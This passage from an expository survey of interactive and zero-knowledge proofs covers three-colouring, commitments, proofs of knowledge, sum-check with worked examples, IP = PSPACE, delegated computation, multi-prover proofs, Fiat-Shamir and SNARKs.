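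A verifier may also start with information from elsewhere, such as the record of an earlier conversation. The 1985 definition did not allow for this, so nobody could prove from it that running one zero-knowledge protocol after another stays zero-knowledge. Goldreich and Oren (1994), in *Definitions and Properties of Zero-Knowledge Proof Systems*, give the verifier an extra input that may contain anything, and give the simulator the same input. They prove that a sequence of protocols that each meet this stronger definition also meets it as a whole. Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, who found the problem independently, made the same change in their journal version.

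### Three colours and locked boxes

Squares and graphs are special cases. To cover all of NP, Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson needed a protocol for only one NP-complete problem, and they chose three-colouring. A graph is three-colourable if each vertex can be coloured red, green or blue so that no edge joins two vertices of the same colour, and such a colouring is the written proof.

Vadhan (2007), in *The Complexity of Zero Knowledge*, explains the protocol with locked boxes. The prover first swaps the colours at random, for example changing red to blue, blue to green and green to red. It then locks the colour of each vertex in a separate box and gives the boxes to the verifier. The verifier picks an edge at random. The prover supplies the keys to the boxes for the two vertices it joins, and the verifier accepts the round if the colours inside differ.

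If the graph is not three-colourable, every way of filling the boxes leaves at least one edge with the same colour at both ends. For example, a graph of four vertices, all joined to each other, has six edges and needs four colours, so the verifier catches a cheating prover with probability at least 1/6 per round. For a graph with 100 edges, the probability may be as low as 1/100. In that case, a cheating prover goes undetected for k rounds with probability 0.99^k, which falls below one in a million after 1,375 rounds.

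The verifier sees only two different colours in each round. Because of the random swap, all six ordered pairs are equally likely, so the verifier could have picked the pair itself. Without a new swap in each round, the verifier could compare rounds and gradually assemble the colouring.

In software, the prover uses commitments in place of the boxes. A commitment is a message that fixes a value without showing it and lets the sender reveal it later. It must be hiding, meaning the receiver cannot read the value early, and binding, meaning the sender cannot change it.

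A prover can encode a colour in two bits and commit to each bit using squares modulo N. The prover publishes N but not its factors, and proves that some number y is a nonsquare with Jacobi symbol 1, the same as a square's. To commit to 0 it sends r² for a random r, and to commit to 1 it sends yr². It opens the commitment by revealing the bit and r. With N = 21 and y = 5, the number 17 can only be a commitment to 1, because 17 is not a square, so even a prover with unlimited computing power cannot open it as 0. The bit stays hidden only if the verifier cannot tell squares from nonsquares, so a real N must be far larger.

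No commitment can be secure against both a sender and a receiver with unlimited computing power. If the commitment message could stand for either value, a powerful enough sender can open it either way. If it could stand for only one, a powerful enough receiver can work out which. Vadhan reports that cryptographers can use any one-way function to build a commitment that is secure against an unlimited sender, or one that is secure against an unlimited receiver.

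The simulator for three-colouring again guesses the question. It chooses an edge, puts two different random colours in the boxes at its ends and fills the other boxes arbitrarily. If the verifier asks about another edge, the simulator rewinds the verifier and tries again. For 100 edges this takes about 100 tries per round, or about 137,500 for all 1,375 rounds, so the simulator still runs in polynomial time. Most of the simulated boxes don't contain a valid colouring, so a judge that could see into them could tell the simulation from a real conversation. If the boxes hide their contents only from fast judges, the protocol is only computationally zero-knowledge.

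### Why this covers all of NP

Because three-colouring is NP-complete, a fast algorithm can translate any claim in NP into a graph that is three-colourable exactly when the claim is true. The usual translations also turn a written proof of the claim into a colouring, so a prover that has the written proof needs no exceptional computing power. Such a prover could show that a logical formula has a solution without revealing the solution or anything else about the formula. In an example from Goldreich and colleagues, the verifier would not learn whether some solution gives two particular variables the same value.

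If one-way functions exist, every claim in NP therefore has a computational zero-knowledge proof. Vadhan adds that, under the same assumption, every such claim also has a statistical zero-knowledge argument. An argument is sound only against provers with limited computing power. The prover's choice of commitment determines whether the protocol is a proof or an argument. Someone who keeps the record of a proof and learns to break the commitments 20 years later can read the colouring. In an argument, the colouring remains hidden, and a cheating prover has to break the commitment during the conversation.

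Goldreich and colleagues report that the result extends from NP to every claim that has an interactive proof, under the same assumption. They also gave perfect zero-knowledge proofs for graph isomorphism and graph non-isomorphism that need no assumption. Anyone is unlikely to do the same for three-colouring. Fortnow showed that if a claim has a statistical zero-knowledge proof, its negation has an interactive proof with a fixed number of messages. If three-colouring had a statistical zero-knowledge proof, all of coNP would have interactive proofs of this kind, and the polynomial hierarchy would collapse.

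Cryptographers wanted the general result because many of their protocols fail if one party secretly breaks the rules. Each party can use a zero-knowledge proof to show that it computed its message correctly from its private data, without revealing the data. Vadhan describes how Yao, and also Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson, used such proofs to let several parties compute a function of their private inputs while revealing only the result. This works for any function that a fast algorithm can compute.

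### Proving that you know something

A prover may need to show that she knows something even when everyone already knows that it exists. Every whole number above 1 has a prime factorisation, for example, so proving that N has one would not show that she has found it. *Zero Knowledge Proofs of Identity* (Feige, Fiat and Shamir, 1987) formally defined what it means to prove such knowledge. The paper gives the example of a mathematician who convinces a sceptic that he has settled Fermat's last theorem, then still open, without revealing whether he has found a proof or a counterexample.

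It is hard to say what a machine knows, because the secret may be stored in its memory in an unrecognisable form or appear only briefly while it runs. The 1985 paper suggested informally that a machine knows a number's factors if another machine can use it to compute them. Feige and colleagues turn this into a test with an extractor, a fast algorithm that can reset the prover to an earlier state and run it again, and does not have to examine the prover's program. A protocol is a proof of knowledge if the extractor can obtain the secret from any prover that convinces the verifier with more than negligible probability.

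In the protocol for squares, the prover sends s = 16, the extractor asks question 0, and the prover replies 10. The extractor then resets the prover to the moment after it sent 16, asks question 1 and receives 20. Dividing 20 by 10 gives 2, a square root of 4. The same calculation established soundness, but here it also shows that the prover knows a root, because the extractor computes one from the prover's own answers.

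The extractor needs a round in which the prover can answer both questions. In 20 rounds there are 2^20, or 1,048,576, sequences of questions. A prover that could answer only one question at every point would pass on only one of these sequences. If a prover succeeds with probability greater than 1 in 1,048,576, there must be a point where it can answer both. The definition requires a success rate well above this so that the extractor can find such a point quickly.

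An ordinary verifier cannot extract the secret this way because it cannot reset the prover. Feige and colleagues point out that the two arguments use resetting for opposite purposes. The extractor resets the prover to get as many answers as possible, while the simulator resets the verifier to escape questions it cannot answer. They also concede that the evidence for knowledge is statistical. One successful conversation suggests that the prover would usually succeed, and only a prover that succeeds often enough must know the secret.

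Feige and colleagues applied zero-knowledge proofs of knowledge mainly to identification. Someone who identifies herself with a password or a card number reveals the same secret every time, and a dishonest verifier can copy it and impersonate her. With a zero-knowledge proof of knowledge, she convinces the verifier that she knows the secret without revealing anything that would help it impersonate her. Feige and colleagues designed their scheme for the weak processors in smart cards and estimated that it was about 100 times as fast as identification based on the RSA cryptosystem.

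A prover can also hide whether the claim is true, which is the only thing an ordinary zero-knowledge proof reveals. This works for claims that have a short written proof if they are true and a short written disproof if they are false. The prover gives a zero-knowledge proof that she knows one or the other, so the verifier learns that she knows the answer, but not what it is.

### One message is not enough

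The protocols for squares and three-colouring both use three messages in each round. Goldreich and Oren proved that some interaction is necessary. If a claim has a zero-knowledge proof with only a single message from the prover, the claim belongs to BPP, which means the verifier could have decided it alone.

To see why, suppose the verifier runs the simulator and checks its message using fresh coins. If the claim is true, this message must pass about as often as a real one, since otherwise the check would distinguish the two. If the claim is false, soundness makes any message unlikely to pass, wherever it comes from. The verifier can therefore find out whether the claim is true without hearing from the prover.

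Two messages, a question and an answer, are not enough either under the stronger definition. A verifier may receive its question from somebody else as part of its extra input and pass it on without knowing how that person made it. The simulator has to answer such questions convincingly when the claim is true. An honest verifier can therefore make up a question, keep its coins secret and send the question to the simulator instead of the prover. Since the simulator has not seen the coins, it can't defend a false claim any better than a prover could, so the verifier can again decide the claim alone.

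This explains why Goldwasser and her colleagues had to add messages to the nonsquare protocol to deal with the verifier that sends 42. No protocol with one question and one answer could have been zero-knowledge against every verifier, unless there were a fast randomised test for squares. The theorem depends on the verifier's extra input. Aiello and Håstad constructed an oracle relative to which a two-message protocol satisfies the 1985 definition for claims outside BPP.

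The prover also needs randomness. In an ordinary interactive proof, a prover that tosses no coins does as well as any other, but Goldreich and Oren show that a zero-knowledge prover without coins can again prove only claims in BPP. The verifier must also have some chance of accepting a false claim. Otherwise, a zero-knowledge protocol can prove only claims that a fast randomised algorithm could decide without ever accepting a false one.

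The limits on messages and coins also hold for arguments. They assume that the two parties share nothing in advance except the claim. Non-interactive zero-knowledge proofs avoid these limits by giving both parties the same random string beforehand. When the parties share only the claim, the theorem is unconditional, unlike the case for IP being larger than NP. If any claim in NP lies outside BPP, as nearly all complexity theorists believe, a prover can write down a proof of it but cannot make the proof zero-knowledge without interaction.

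## How large a claim can a fast verifier check?

The protocols for nonsquares and graphs go at most a little beyond written proofs. Until late 1989, most complexity theorists thought that interactive proofs in general reached little further. They did not expect that a prover could convince a fast verifier that a logical formula has no solution, or that a graph has no three-colouring. Lund, Fortnow and colleagues (1992), in *Algebraic Methods for Interactive Proof Systems*, showed that a prover can do both, using what is now called the sum-check protocol. According to Mittmann (2006), in *IP = PSPACE*, their result dates from 13 December 1989, and Adi Shamir extended it to all of PSPACE on 26 December.

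### From a formula to a polynomial

The protocol proves claims about counting. In the formula "(x1 or x2) and x3", for example, each variable is either 0 (false) or 1 (true), and the prover claims that exactly three of the eight possible assignments make the formula true. The claim is correct because x3 must be 1 and at least one of x1 and x2 must be 1. A verifier can check this by hand, but a formula with 100 variables has 2^100 assignments, or about 10^30.

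Spot checks are of no use here. If the prover's count is wrong by one, a verifier who tries a million random assignments will almost certainly miss the error. The protocol therefore begins by turning the formula into a polynomial, a step called arithmetisation. "Not a" becomes 1 − a, "a and b" becomes ab, and "a or b" becomes a + b − ab. These expressions agree with the logical ones whenever a and b are 0 or 1. The formula becomes

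g = (x1 + x2 − x1x2)x3,

and the number of solutions is the sum of g over all eight assignments.

The polynomial also has values at points with no logical meaning, such as x1 = 5, and the verifier asks its questions there. Two different one-variable polynomials of degree at most d agree at no more than d points, because their difference has at most d roots. If the prover sends a wrong polynomial, it therefore differs from the correct one at almost every point, and a check at a random point will probably expose the error.

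Both parties calculate modulo a prime, here 97, so that the numbers stay small and the verifier can choose each point from a finite set with equal probability. The prime must be larger than the number of assignments, because otherwise two different counts could leave the same remainder.

### One run modulo 97

The protocol removes one variable in each round:

1. The prover leaves x1 open as X and adds up g over the four choices of x2 and x3. When x3 = 0, g is 0. When x3 = 1, g is X for x2 = 0 and 1 for x2 = 1. The prover therefore sends X + 1. The verifier checks that the values at X = 0 and X = 1, which are 1 and 2, add up to the claimed 3. It then picks the random point 5 and computes 5 + 1 = 6. The prover now has to show that g adds up to 6 when x1 = 5.
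2. The prover leaves x2 open and sends 5 − 4X. The values at 0 and 1 are 5 and 1, which add up to 6. The verifier picks 10 and computes 5 − 40 = −35, which is 62 modulo 97.
3. The prover leaves x3 open and sends 62X. The values at 0 and 1 are 0 and 62, which add up to 62. The verifier picks 7 and computes 434, which is 46 modulo 97.

No variables remain, so the verifier can finish without the prover. It substitutes 5, 10 and 7 into g and gets (5 + 10 − 50) × 7 = −245, which is also 46 modulo 97. The values match, so it accepts.

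### A prover who claims 4

A prover who claims four solutions cannot send X + 1 in the first round, because the values of X + 1 at 0 and 1 add up to 3. The prover has to send some other line, such as 2X + 1, whose values 1 and 3 add up to 4. The table compares this prover with the honest one when the verifier picks the same random points for both.

| Round | Random point | Honest polynomial | Its value there | False polynomial | Its value there |
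|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | X + 1 | 6 | 2X + 1 | 11 |
| 2 | 10 | 5 − 4X | 62 | X + 5 | 15 |
| 3 | 7 | 62X | 46 | 15X | 8 |

The lying prover passes every check on the sums, but at the end the verifier computes 46 itself, compares it with the prover's 8 and rejects. Because the prover started with a false count of 4, it had to defend 11 instead of 6, then 15 instead of 62, and finally 8 instead of 46.

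The prover escapes detection only if the verifier picks a point where the false line crosses the true one. After that, the prover's remaining claim is true, so it can answer honestly. Two different lines meet in at most one point, so the verifier picks such a point with probability at most 1/97 in each round and at most 3/97, or about 3.1%, across the three rounds.

For a polynomial with n variables and degree at most d in each, the soundness error with a prime p is at most nd/p. For example, a formula might have 100 variables and 400 conditions joined by "and", where each condition is an "or" of three different variables or their negations. Its polynomial has degree at most 400 in each variable, so with a prime above 2^100 the error is below one in 10^25. To check a count over 2^100 assignments, the verifier reads 100 polynomials with at most 401 coefficients each and evaluates g once.

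The verifier doesn't need secret coins, since it announces each random point as soon as it picks it, but the prover must not know the point before sending its polynomial. A prover that knew the verifier would pick 5 could open with 77 + 44X. Modulo 97, this line's values at 0 and 1 add up to 4, and its value at 5 is 6, which is the correct value. The prover could then answer truthfully to the end, and the verifier would accept.

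A claim that a formula has no solution is a claim that the number of solutions is 0. Once Merlin or Arthur has translated the seating problem into a formula, Merlin can use the protocol to convince Arthur that no peaceful seating exists at the Round Table.

### Counting marriages

Lund and colleagues credit the version for formulas to Babai and Fortnow and to Shamir. Their own protocol is for the permanent of a matrix. For a matrix of zeros and ones, the permanent is the number of ways to pair every row with a different column so that each pair meets at a 1. If the rows are Arthur's knights, the columns are the ladies, and a 1 marks mutual interest, the permanent is the number of ways to marry everyone.

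The permanent of an N × N matrix is a weighted sum of N permanents of smaller matrices, one for each lady whom the first knight might marry. Expanding all of these in the same way would leave the verifier with N! cases, so it merges claims as it goes. Suppose the prover claims that the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (1, 0) has permanent 1, and that the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (1, 1) has permanent 2. Both matrices have rows (1, 1) and (1, x), with x = 0 in the first and x = 1 in the second. The prover sends the permanent of this general matrix, x + 1, and the verifier checks that it equals 1 when x = 0 and 2 when x = 1. The verifier then picks a random x, such as 5, and has only one claim left to check, that the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (1, 5) has permanent 6. If either of the original claims was false, the new one is almost certainly false too.

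Repeating this leaves a single 1 × 1 matrix, and the verifier can read its permanent directly. The total soundness error is below N³/p for a prime p between N! and 2 × N!. For ten knights and ten ladies, this is less than 0.03%.

Two earlier theorems make this result about marriages far more general. Valiant had shown that counting the solutions to any NP problem can be translated into computing the permanent of a matrix of zeros and ones. Toda had shown that a fast algorithm with access to such counts can decide every problem in the polynomial hierarchy. Every claim in the hierarchy, including those in coNP, therefore has an interactive proof. The original protocol takes about N² rounds, and Babai reduced this to about N by merging all N claims at once. A protocol with a fixed number of rounds is unlikely, because it would make the hierarchy collapse.

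### From counting to games

PSPACE contains many questions about games. Suppose two players take turns choosing 0 or 1, for 100 moves in total. The first player can force a win if there exists an opening move such that, for every reply, there exists a next move, and so on, that leads to a win for the first player. A full written strategy would have to cover 2^50 sequences of replies, or about 10^15. A formula that starts with such a chain of "there exists" and "for every" is called a quantified formula. Deciding whether quantified formulas are true is PSPACE-complete, so an interactive proof for this problem gives an interactive proof for everything in PSPACE.

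Shamir supplied one, which Katz (2011) presents in *Notes on Complexity Theory* in a simplified form due to Shen. If a polynomial f(y) is 1 when a statement about y is true and 0 when it is false, then "for every y" becomes f(0) × f(1), and "there exists a y" becomes 1 − (1 − f(0))(1 − f(1)).

For example, the statement "for every x there exists a y that differs from x" requires that exactly one of x and y be 1, which gives the polynomial (x + y − xy)(1 − xy). This equals x when y = 0 and 1 − x when y = 1, so "there exists a y" turns it into 1 − (1 − x)x, or 1 − x + x². That equals 1 at both x = 0 and x = 1, so "for every x" gives 1 × 1 = 1, and the statement is true.

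Removing the quantifiers one at a time, as in sum-check, does not work because the degrees grow too fast. Each quantifier multiplies two copies of what follows it and can double the degree of every remaining variable. In the example, x had degree 1 in both copies and degree 2 in their product. After 100 quantifiers the polynomial might have more than 2^100 coefficients, too many for the verifier to read.

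The remedy relies on 0 and 1 not changing when squared. Replacing x² with x turns 1 − x + x² into 1 and keeps the same values at 0 and 1. The two polynomials differ at other points, so the verifier has to check the replacement. Suppose it must confirm that the reduced polynomial has the value 1 at x = 5. The prover sends the unreduced polynomial, 1 − X + X². The verifier draws the straight line through its values at 0 and 1, which are both 1, and sees that this line has the value 1 at 5. It then picks a new random point, such as 8, and computes 1 − 8 + 64 = 57. The prover must next show that the unreduced polynomial really has the value 57 at 8.

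Katz reduces every open variable in this way after each quantifier, so a formula with n variables takes n(n + 3)/2 rounds, which is 5,150 for 100 variables. With m conditions of three terms each and a prime q, the soundness error is at most (3mn + n²)/q. The final value can only be 0 or 1, so q need not exceed the number of assignments. For 100 variables and 400 conditions, a 20-digit prime keeps the error below 1 in 10^13.

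Shamir's original proof avoided high degrees differently. He turned "there exists" into a sum, which does not raise the degree, and added variables to the formula until at most one "for every" came between the place where a variable is introduced and any later use of it. SLMath's *IPs for PSPACE* (2021) calls such formulas simple. The formula "There is an x1 such that for every x2, (x1 or x2) and, for every x3, (x1 or x3)" is not simple, because two "for every" quantifiers come between the place where x1 is introduced and its last use.

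### Why interactive proofs reach no further

A computer with polynomial memory can work out how well the best possible prover would do, so no interactive proof can go beyond PSPACE. By the theorem of Goldwasser and Sipser, it is enough to consider verifiers with public coins. The possible conversations about a claim form a tree, and each path ends in 1 if the verifier accepts and 0 if it rejects. The computer works backwards from these values. It assigns the largest of the values that follow to each point where the prover speaks, because the best prover would choose it. It assigns the average of the values that follow, weighted by their probabilities, to each point where the verifier speaks. The value at the root is the highest probability with which any prover can make the verifier accept. It is at least 2/3 if the claim is true and at most 1/3 if it is false.

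A conversation of 20 messages with 100 bits each has 2^2000 possible paths, so this calculation may take an extremely long time. But it needs only polynomial memory, because the computer can follow one path at a time and reuse the memory, storing only the current path and a running maximum or average for each point along it. IP is therefore contained in PSPACE. Shamir's protocol gives the reverse containment, so the two are equal.

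Gozon and Tian say, very informally, that a fast verifier can check the answer to any computational problem one could ever dream of solving. This is fair for exactly defined problems that can be solved in polynomial memory, but it assumes the prover can give the answers. They also call the proof "highly unnatural", because the prover has to answer with the coefficients of polynomials.

### How powerful must the prover be?

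Soundness holds against provers of unlimited power, but the honest prover needs only polynomial memory and enough time. With these it can run the tree calculation, which finds the best move at every point, so no other prover can do better.

The honest prover may still need more power than the claim seems to call for. In the graph protocol, a prover that can solve graph isomorphism can prove non-isomorphism. But to prove by sum-check that a formula has no solution, the prover has to count solutions, which appears to be much harder than telling whether any exist. Lund and colleagues left open whether some other protocol could work with a prover that can only tell whether formulas have solutions.

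The permanent avoids this mismatch because the verifier asks only about other permanents. A user can therefore test a program that is meant to compute permanents. After the program computes the permanent of a matrix A, the user runs the verifier with the program as the prover. If the verifier accepts, the answer for A is almost certainly right. If it rejects, the program has made a mistake on some matrix, though not necessarily on A.

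A user can compute a permanent correctly with a program that is sometimes wrong. For an N × N matrix A, the user picks a random matrix R and asks for the permanents of A + R, A + 2R, and so on up to A + (N + 1)R, modulo a prime larger than N + 1. These values lie on a polynomial of degree at most N, so the N + 1 answers determine it, and its value at 0 is the permanent of A. Each matrix in the list is uniformly random on its own, so if the program errs on at most one matrix in 3(N + 1), all the answers are right with probability at least 2/3. Repeating the process with a new R each time and taking the most common result makes an error unlikely.

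The same idea shows when a written proof could replace a conversation. If a circuit of polynomial size could compute permanents, which few theorists believe, the prover could send that circuit in a single message, and the verifier could run it instead of questioning the prover. The prover could then publish a proof of any true claim in the polynomial hierarchy, and readers could check it later with random coins.

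### Checking ordinary computations

These protocols were no help in checking real computations, because the honest prover needs exponential time. For a formula with 100 variables, the obvious way to find the first polynomial is to add up 2^99 terms. Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum (2017), in *Delegating Computation*, point out that the earlier provers need more than polynomial time even for easier claims, such as those about computations that use only logarithmic memory. The standard translation turns a computation with s bits of memory into a quantified formula with about s² variables. A program with 20 bits of memory can finish in about a million steps, but the prover might have to add up something like 2^400 terms.

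The verifier was also no use for polynomial-time problems, because a verifier that may take any polynomial amount of time can solve them itself.

Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum designed their protocol, first published in 2008, for a client that hands a long computation to a machine it does not trust. Volunteer projects such as SETI@home, which searched radio signals for signs of intelligent life, sent work to thousands of strangers' computers, any of which might return a false result. A small sensor might need a mainframe to check a digital signature. In such cases, the prover must run in polynomial time and the verifier must be much faster. Protocols that meet both requirements are called doubly efficient. The paper's subtitle, "Interactive Proofs for Muggles", refers to the people without magic in the Harry Potter books, because the prover no longer needs Merlin's unlimited computing power.

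The protocol treats a computation as a circuit of gates arranged in layers. Each gate adds or multiplies two values from the layer below. The number of gates measures the total work, and the number of layers, or depth, measures how long the computation would take if all the gates in a layer worked at once. Multiplying two 1,000 × 1,000 matrices takes about two billion gates but only 11 layers, one to multiply the entries and ten to add the products in pairs.

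For a circuit with S gates, d layers and n inputs, the prover runs in time polynomial in S, and the verifier runs in time n multiplied by a polynomial in d and log S. If the depth is polynomial in log n, the verifier needs little more time than it takes to read the input. The basic protocol has a soundness error of 1/2, and repeating the protocol reduces it.

### One layer at a time

The prover and verifier work from the output back to the input. They treat the values in each layer as values of a polynomial. A layer with the four values 3, 1, 4 and 1, for example, becomes

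f(x, y) = 3(1 − x)(1 − y) + (1 − x)y + 4x(1 − y) + xy,

which equals 3, 1, 4 and 1 at the points (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1). Modulo 97, its value at (5, 10) is 35. If someone changes the first value from 3 to 2, the polynomial changes at every point except those where x or y is 1. That is 9,216 of the 9,409 points, so one wrong gate affects almost every place where the verifier might look.

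The prover starts with a claim about the output, which the verifier turns into a claim about the top layer's polynomial at one random point. That value is a weighted sum over the layer's gates, and each gate depends on two gates in the layer below. The sum-check protocol therefore reduces the claim to claims about the lower layer's polynomial at two random points. The verifier merges these into one claim by drawing a line through the points, as in the protocol for permanents, and moves down a layer. If the claim about the output is false, the claim about every layer is also false, except with small probability. The bottom layer's polynomial represents the input, so the verifier can evaluate it without help.

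The prover saves time by working on one layer of the computation at a time, whereas the earlier protocols turned the entire computation into a single algebraic expression.

The verifier also needs to know how the gates are connected, but it doesn't have time to read a description of two billion gates. The theorem therefore covers circuits with a structure regular enough for a program with very little memory to generate. For some of these, the verifier can calculate what it needs from the short description. For the rest, the prover supplies the information and proves it correct with a smaller run of the same protocol. If the circuit has no regular structure, the verifier can study it in advance, which takes about as long as running it, and keep a short summary. Each summary works for only one proof, since a prover that had seen the random points could cheat the next time.

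The main limitation is circuit depth. If each step of a computation has to wait for the one before, the circuit has about as many layers as steps, and the verifier saves no time, though it can still save memory. Goldwasser and colleagues show that a verifier with public coins, polynomial time and only logarithmic memory can check everything in P. Earlier work had shown that such a verifier can check nothing outside P, so the two results together show that P is exactly what these verifiers can check.

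Cormode, Mitzenmacher and Thaler built the first working system for checking delegated computations on this protocol, and other groups followed. Rothblum, Vadhan and Wigderson used it for a verifier that reads only a small part of the input and so can check only that the input is close to one for which the claim is true. In *Constant-round interactive proofs for delegating computation*, Reingold, Rothblum and Rothblum (2016) reduced the number of rounds to a constant for polynomial-time computations with limited memory, even deep ones. All of these protocols require a precise description of every step, so they do not directly cover computations that consult a human judge or another oracle. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) design new protocols for those computations in *How to Avoid Debate*.

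### Questioning two provers separately

A single prover hears every question and can adjust each answer to fit its earlier ones. Ben-Or, Goldwasser, Kilian and Wigderson proposed questioning two or more provers who cannot communicate with each other. The provers cooperate and may agree on any strategy beforehand, but once the questions begin, none of them knows what the verifier has asked the others.

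Suppose a short program describes a graph with 2^100 vertices, and two provers claim that it is three-colourable. The verifier picks an edge, asks one prover for the colours of both ends, and asks the other for the colour of one of them. The second prover does not know which edge the verifier picked, so its answer can depend only on the vertex. Its answers therefore define a fixed colouring, and the first prover risks a contradiction whenever it departs from that colouring. The verifier can thus query a colouring that is too large to write down and exists only as the provers' joint plan. Separating the provers has the same effect as making them commit to a colouring in advance. Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum had only one prover, so they needed their layer-by-layer method instead.

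A random check would almost certainly miss one badly coloured edge among so many. Babai, Fortnow and Lund solved this by having the provers encode the colouring as a polynomial, so that the sum-check protocol can check all the edges together. To finish the protocol, the verifier needs the polynomial's value at a random point, which it gets from the second prover. It also has to test whether the second prover's answers come from a low-degree polynomial.

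They used this method to prove that MIP, the class of claims that a fast verifier can check by questioning several separated provers, equals NEXP. NEXP is the class of claims with written proofs of up to exponential length that a verifier could check in exponential time. Using more than two provers does not enlarge the class MIP.

NEXP is provably larger than NP, so MIP = NEXP implies that questioning two separated provers is more powerful than reading a short proof. Nobody has proved the same for a single prover.

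If the provers may also share entangled quantum particles, the class becomes RE, as Ji, Natarajan, Vidick, Wright and Yuen showed in 2020 (MIP* = RE). RE includes claims that no algorithm can decide, such as the claim that a given program will eventually stop.

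## Can a written proof replace the questions?

The protocols described so far need a verifier who is present to ask questions, and the conversation convinces only that verifier. This is impractical for a company with millions of customers, or for someone who wants a proof that people can still check in ten years. In sum-check and the layer-by-layer protocol built on it, however, the verifier contributes only random numbers, which it announces openly. If the prover could take these numbers from a source it does not control, it could write out the whole conversation alone and publish it.

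### Taking the questions from a hash function

Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir proposed such a source in 1986. A cryptographic hash function turns a message of any length into a short string, which for SHA-256 is 256 bits long. Anyone can compute the string quickly, but changing one letter of the message produces an apparently unrelated one. Nobody knows a better way to get a particular string than to try one message after another.

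The prover writes its first message, hashes it together with the claim, and uses the result as the verifier's first question. It writes its answer, hashes everything written so far to get the second question, and repeats this until the proof is complete. A reader checks the proof by recomputing every hash and then making the verifier's usual checks. In sum-check, a prover that knew the random points in advance could cheat. With hashing, it learns each point only after choosing a polynomial, and changing the polynomial changes the point.

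The method works only for protocols with public coins. It cannot replace the colour-blind verifier's secret coin tosses, because the prover can also compute the hash.

A dishonest prover that writes the proof alone can also discard a failed attempt and try again, whereas in a conversation one wrong guess leads to rejection. Suppose y is not a square, and the prover tries to show that it is with 20 consecutive rounds of the protocol for squares, taking each of the verifier's bits from a hash. Like the simulator, it can guess each bit, prepare a number s to suit the guess, and try another s if the hash gives the other bit. It needs about 40 hashes to produce a convincing proof of the false claim.

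The remedy is to put the numbers s for all the rounds in one message and take all the bits from a single hash. With 20 rounds, a liar then needs about a million tries, which a computer can make in a moment, but with 128 rounds the liar needs about 2^128. Sum-check similarly needs a large set of random points, because modulo 97 a liar would hit a lucky point after about 97 tries. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, describes a proof system for language models that draws its random points for sum-check from a set of about 2^124.

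Cryptographers analyse the method by pretending that the hash function is an oracle that returns a fresh random string for every new input. In this random oracle model, computing Q hashes multiplies a prover's chance of cheating successfully by at most about Q. For Sable, Solberg calculates an error of 2^−103 per attempt, so a cheating prover that computes 2^60 hashes succeeds with probability at most 2^−43, or about one in nine trillion. The figure includes the effect of a puzzle that the prover must solve before it learns the last questions, which takes about a billion hashes. A prover with unlimited time could keep trying until it succeeded, so the result is an argument and no longer a proof in the strict sense.

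The written record convinces anyone who trusts the hash function, because every reader can check that each question was derived from the message before it. Fiat and Shamir used this for digital signatures. A signer who knows a secret square root includes a document in the input to the hash, and the resulting proof shows that someone with that secret approved the document.

### Sharing a random string

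The shared random string that lets non-interactive zero-knowledge proofs escape Goldreich and Oren's theorem was an idea of Blum, Feldman and Micali in 1988.

A later construction by Feige, Lapidot and Shamir shows why the string helps. It uses a pseudorandom generator, which stretches a short random seed of, say, 128 bits into a 256-bit string that looks random to any fast algorithm. The prover shows that either the claim is true or the shared string is a possible output of the generator, without revealing which. There are 2^128 seeds and 2^256 strings, so a truly random string is a possible output with probability at most 2^−128. If the claim is false, the prover's either-or statement is therefore almost certainly false too. The simulator, which is allowed to choose the shared string, picks a seed, uses the generator's output as the string and proves the second alternative.

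Whoever chooses the string can therefore forge proofs, so the parties need one that nobody controlled. Some systems for short proofs require a string with a special structure, and users have to trust its maker to destroy the secret numbers used to make it. Other systems avoid this step, called a trusted setup. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) describes one such system for the DeepSeek language model. The system uses the Fiat-Shamir method to remove the questions.

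### Short proofs of long computations

A proof without questions can still be long, and a reader who checks only a few parts of it will probably miss a single mistake. Probabilistically checkable proofs solve this by encoding the written proof so that an error in one place affects a large part of the encoding. The polynomials in the layer-by-layer protocol spread errors in a layer's values in the same way.

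Arora, Lund, Motwani, Sudan and Szegedy completed the PCP theorem in 1992, building on work by Arora and Safra. They proved that every true claim in NP has a written proof of polynomial length that a verifier can check by reading a fixed number of bits at random positions, however long the claim is. If the claim is false, every string fails the check with probability at least 1/2.

However, sending this whole string to the verifier would take too long. If the prover kept it and reported only the bits the verifier asked for, it could invent them to suit the question. In 1992 Joe Kilian made the prover commit to the string first, using a Merkle tree. The prover hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until only one hash, the root, remains. It sends the root to the verifier, which picks random positions in the string. The prover then reveals the entries there, along with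 the neighbouring hashes on the path up to the root.

For a string with 2^30 entries, about a billion, the root takes 32 bytes and each opened entry needs 30 hashes, or 960 bytes. If one check reads three entries and catches a false proof half the time, 100 checks reduce the chance of accepting a false proof to 2^−100 and take less than 300 kilobytes. Doubling the length of the string adds only 32 bytes per opened entry.

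Silvio Micali then removed the remaining questions by taking the positions from a hash of the root. The result is a succinct non-interactive argument (SNARG), one short message that anyone can check quickly. If an extractor can also recover the written proof from a successful prover, the argument is a SNARK (the K stands for knowledge). A zk-SNARK is also zero-knowledge.

Soundness again depends on the prover's limited computing power. There are far more strings than roots, so an unlimited prover could find different strings with the same root and open whichever suited it. Craig Gentry and Daniel Wichs showed in 2011 that the usual kind of security proof, which turns any successful cheat into an algorithm for some well-defined hard problem, cannot establish the soundness of a SNARG for all of NP. Designers therefore usually rely on the random oracle model or on unusually strong assumptions.

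### Programs that predict their own questions

A real hash function is not a random oracle, because it is a short program that everyone can read. In 2003, Shafi Goldwasser and Yael Kalai built on an idea of Boaz Barak's to construct a protocol that is sound as a conversation but unsound after the Fiat-Shamir method, whichever hash function one chooses. The verifier accepts ordinary proofs, but it also accepts a prover that committed in advance to a short program that outputs the verifier's next question. In a conversation, no short program chosen beforehand is likely to output the verifier's long random question. The Fiat-Shamir method uses the hash function to compute the question, so a cheating prover can commit to the hash function and be accepted.

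For two decades, all the known examples were protocols designed to fail. Then *How to Prove False Statements* (Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov, 2025) attacked a standard protocol, the layer-by-layer protocol of Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum. The attack is on a version where the prover first commits to a private input of the computation, which practical systems also use.

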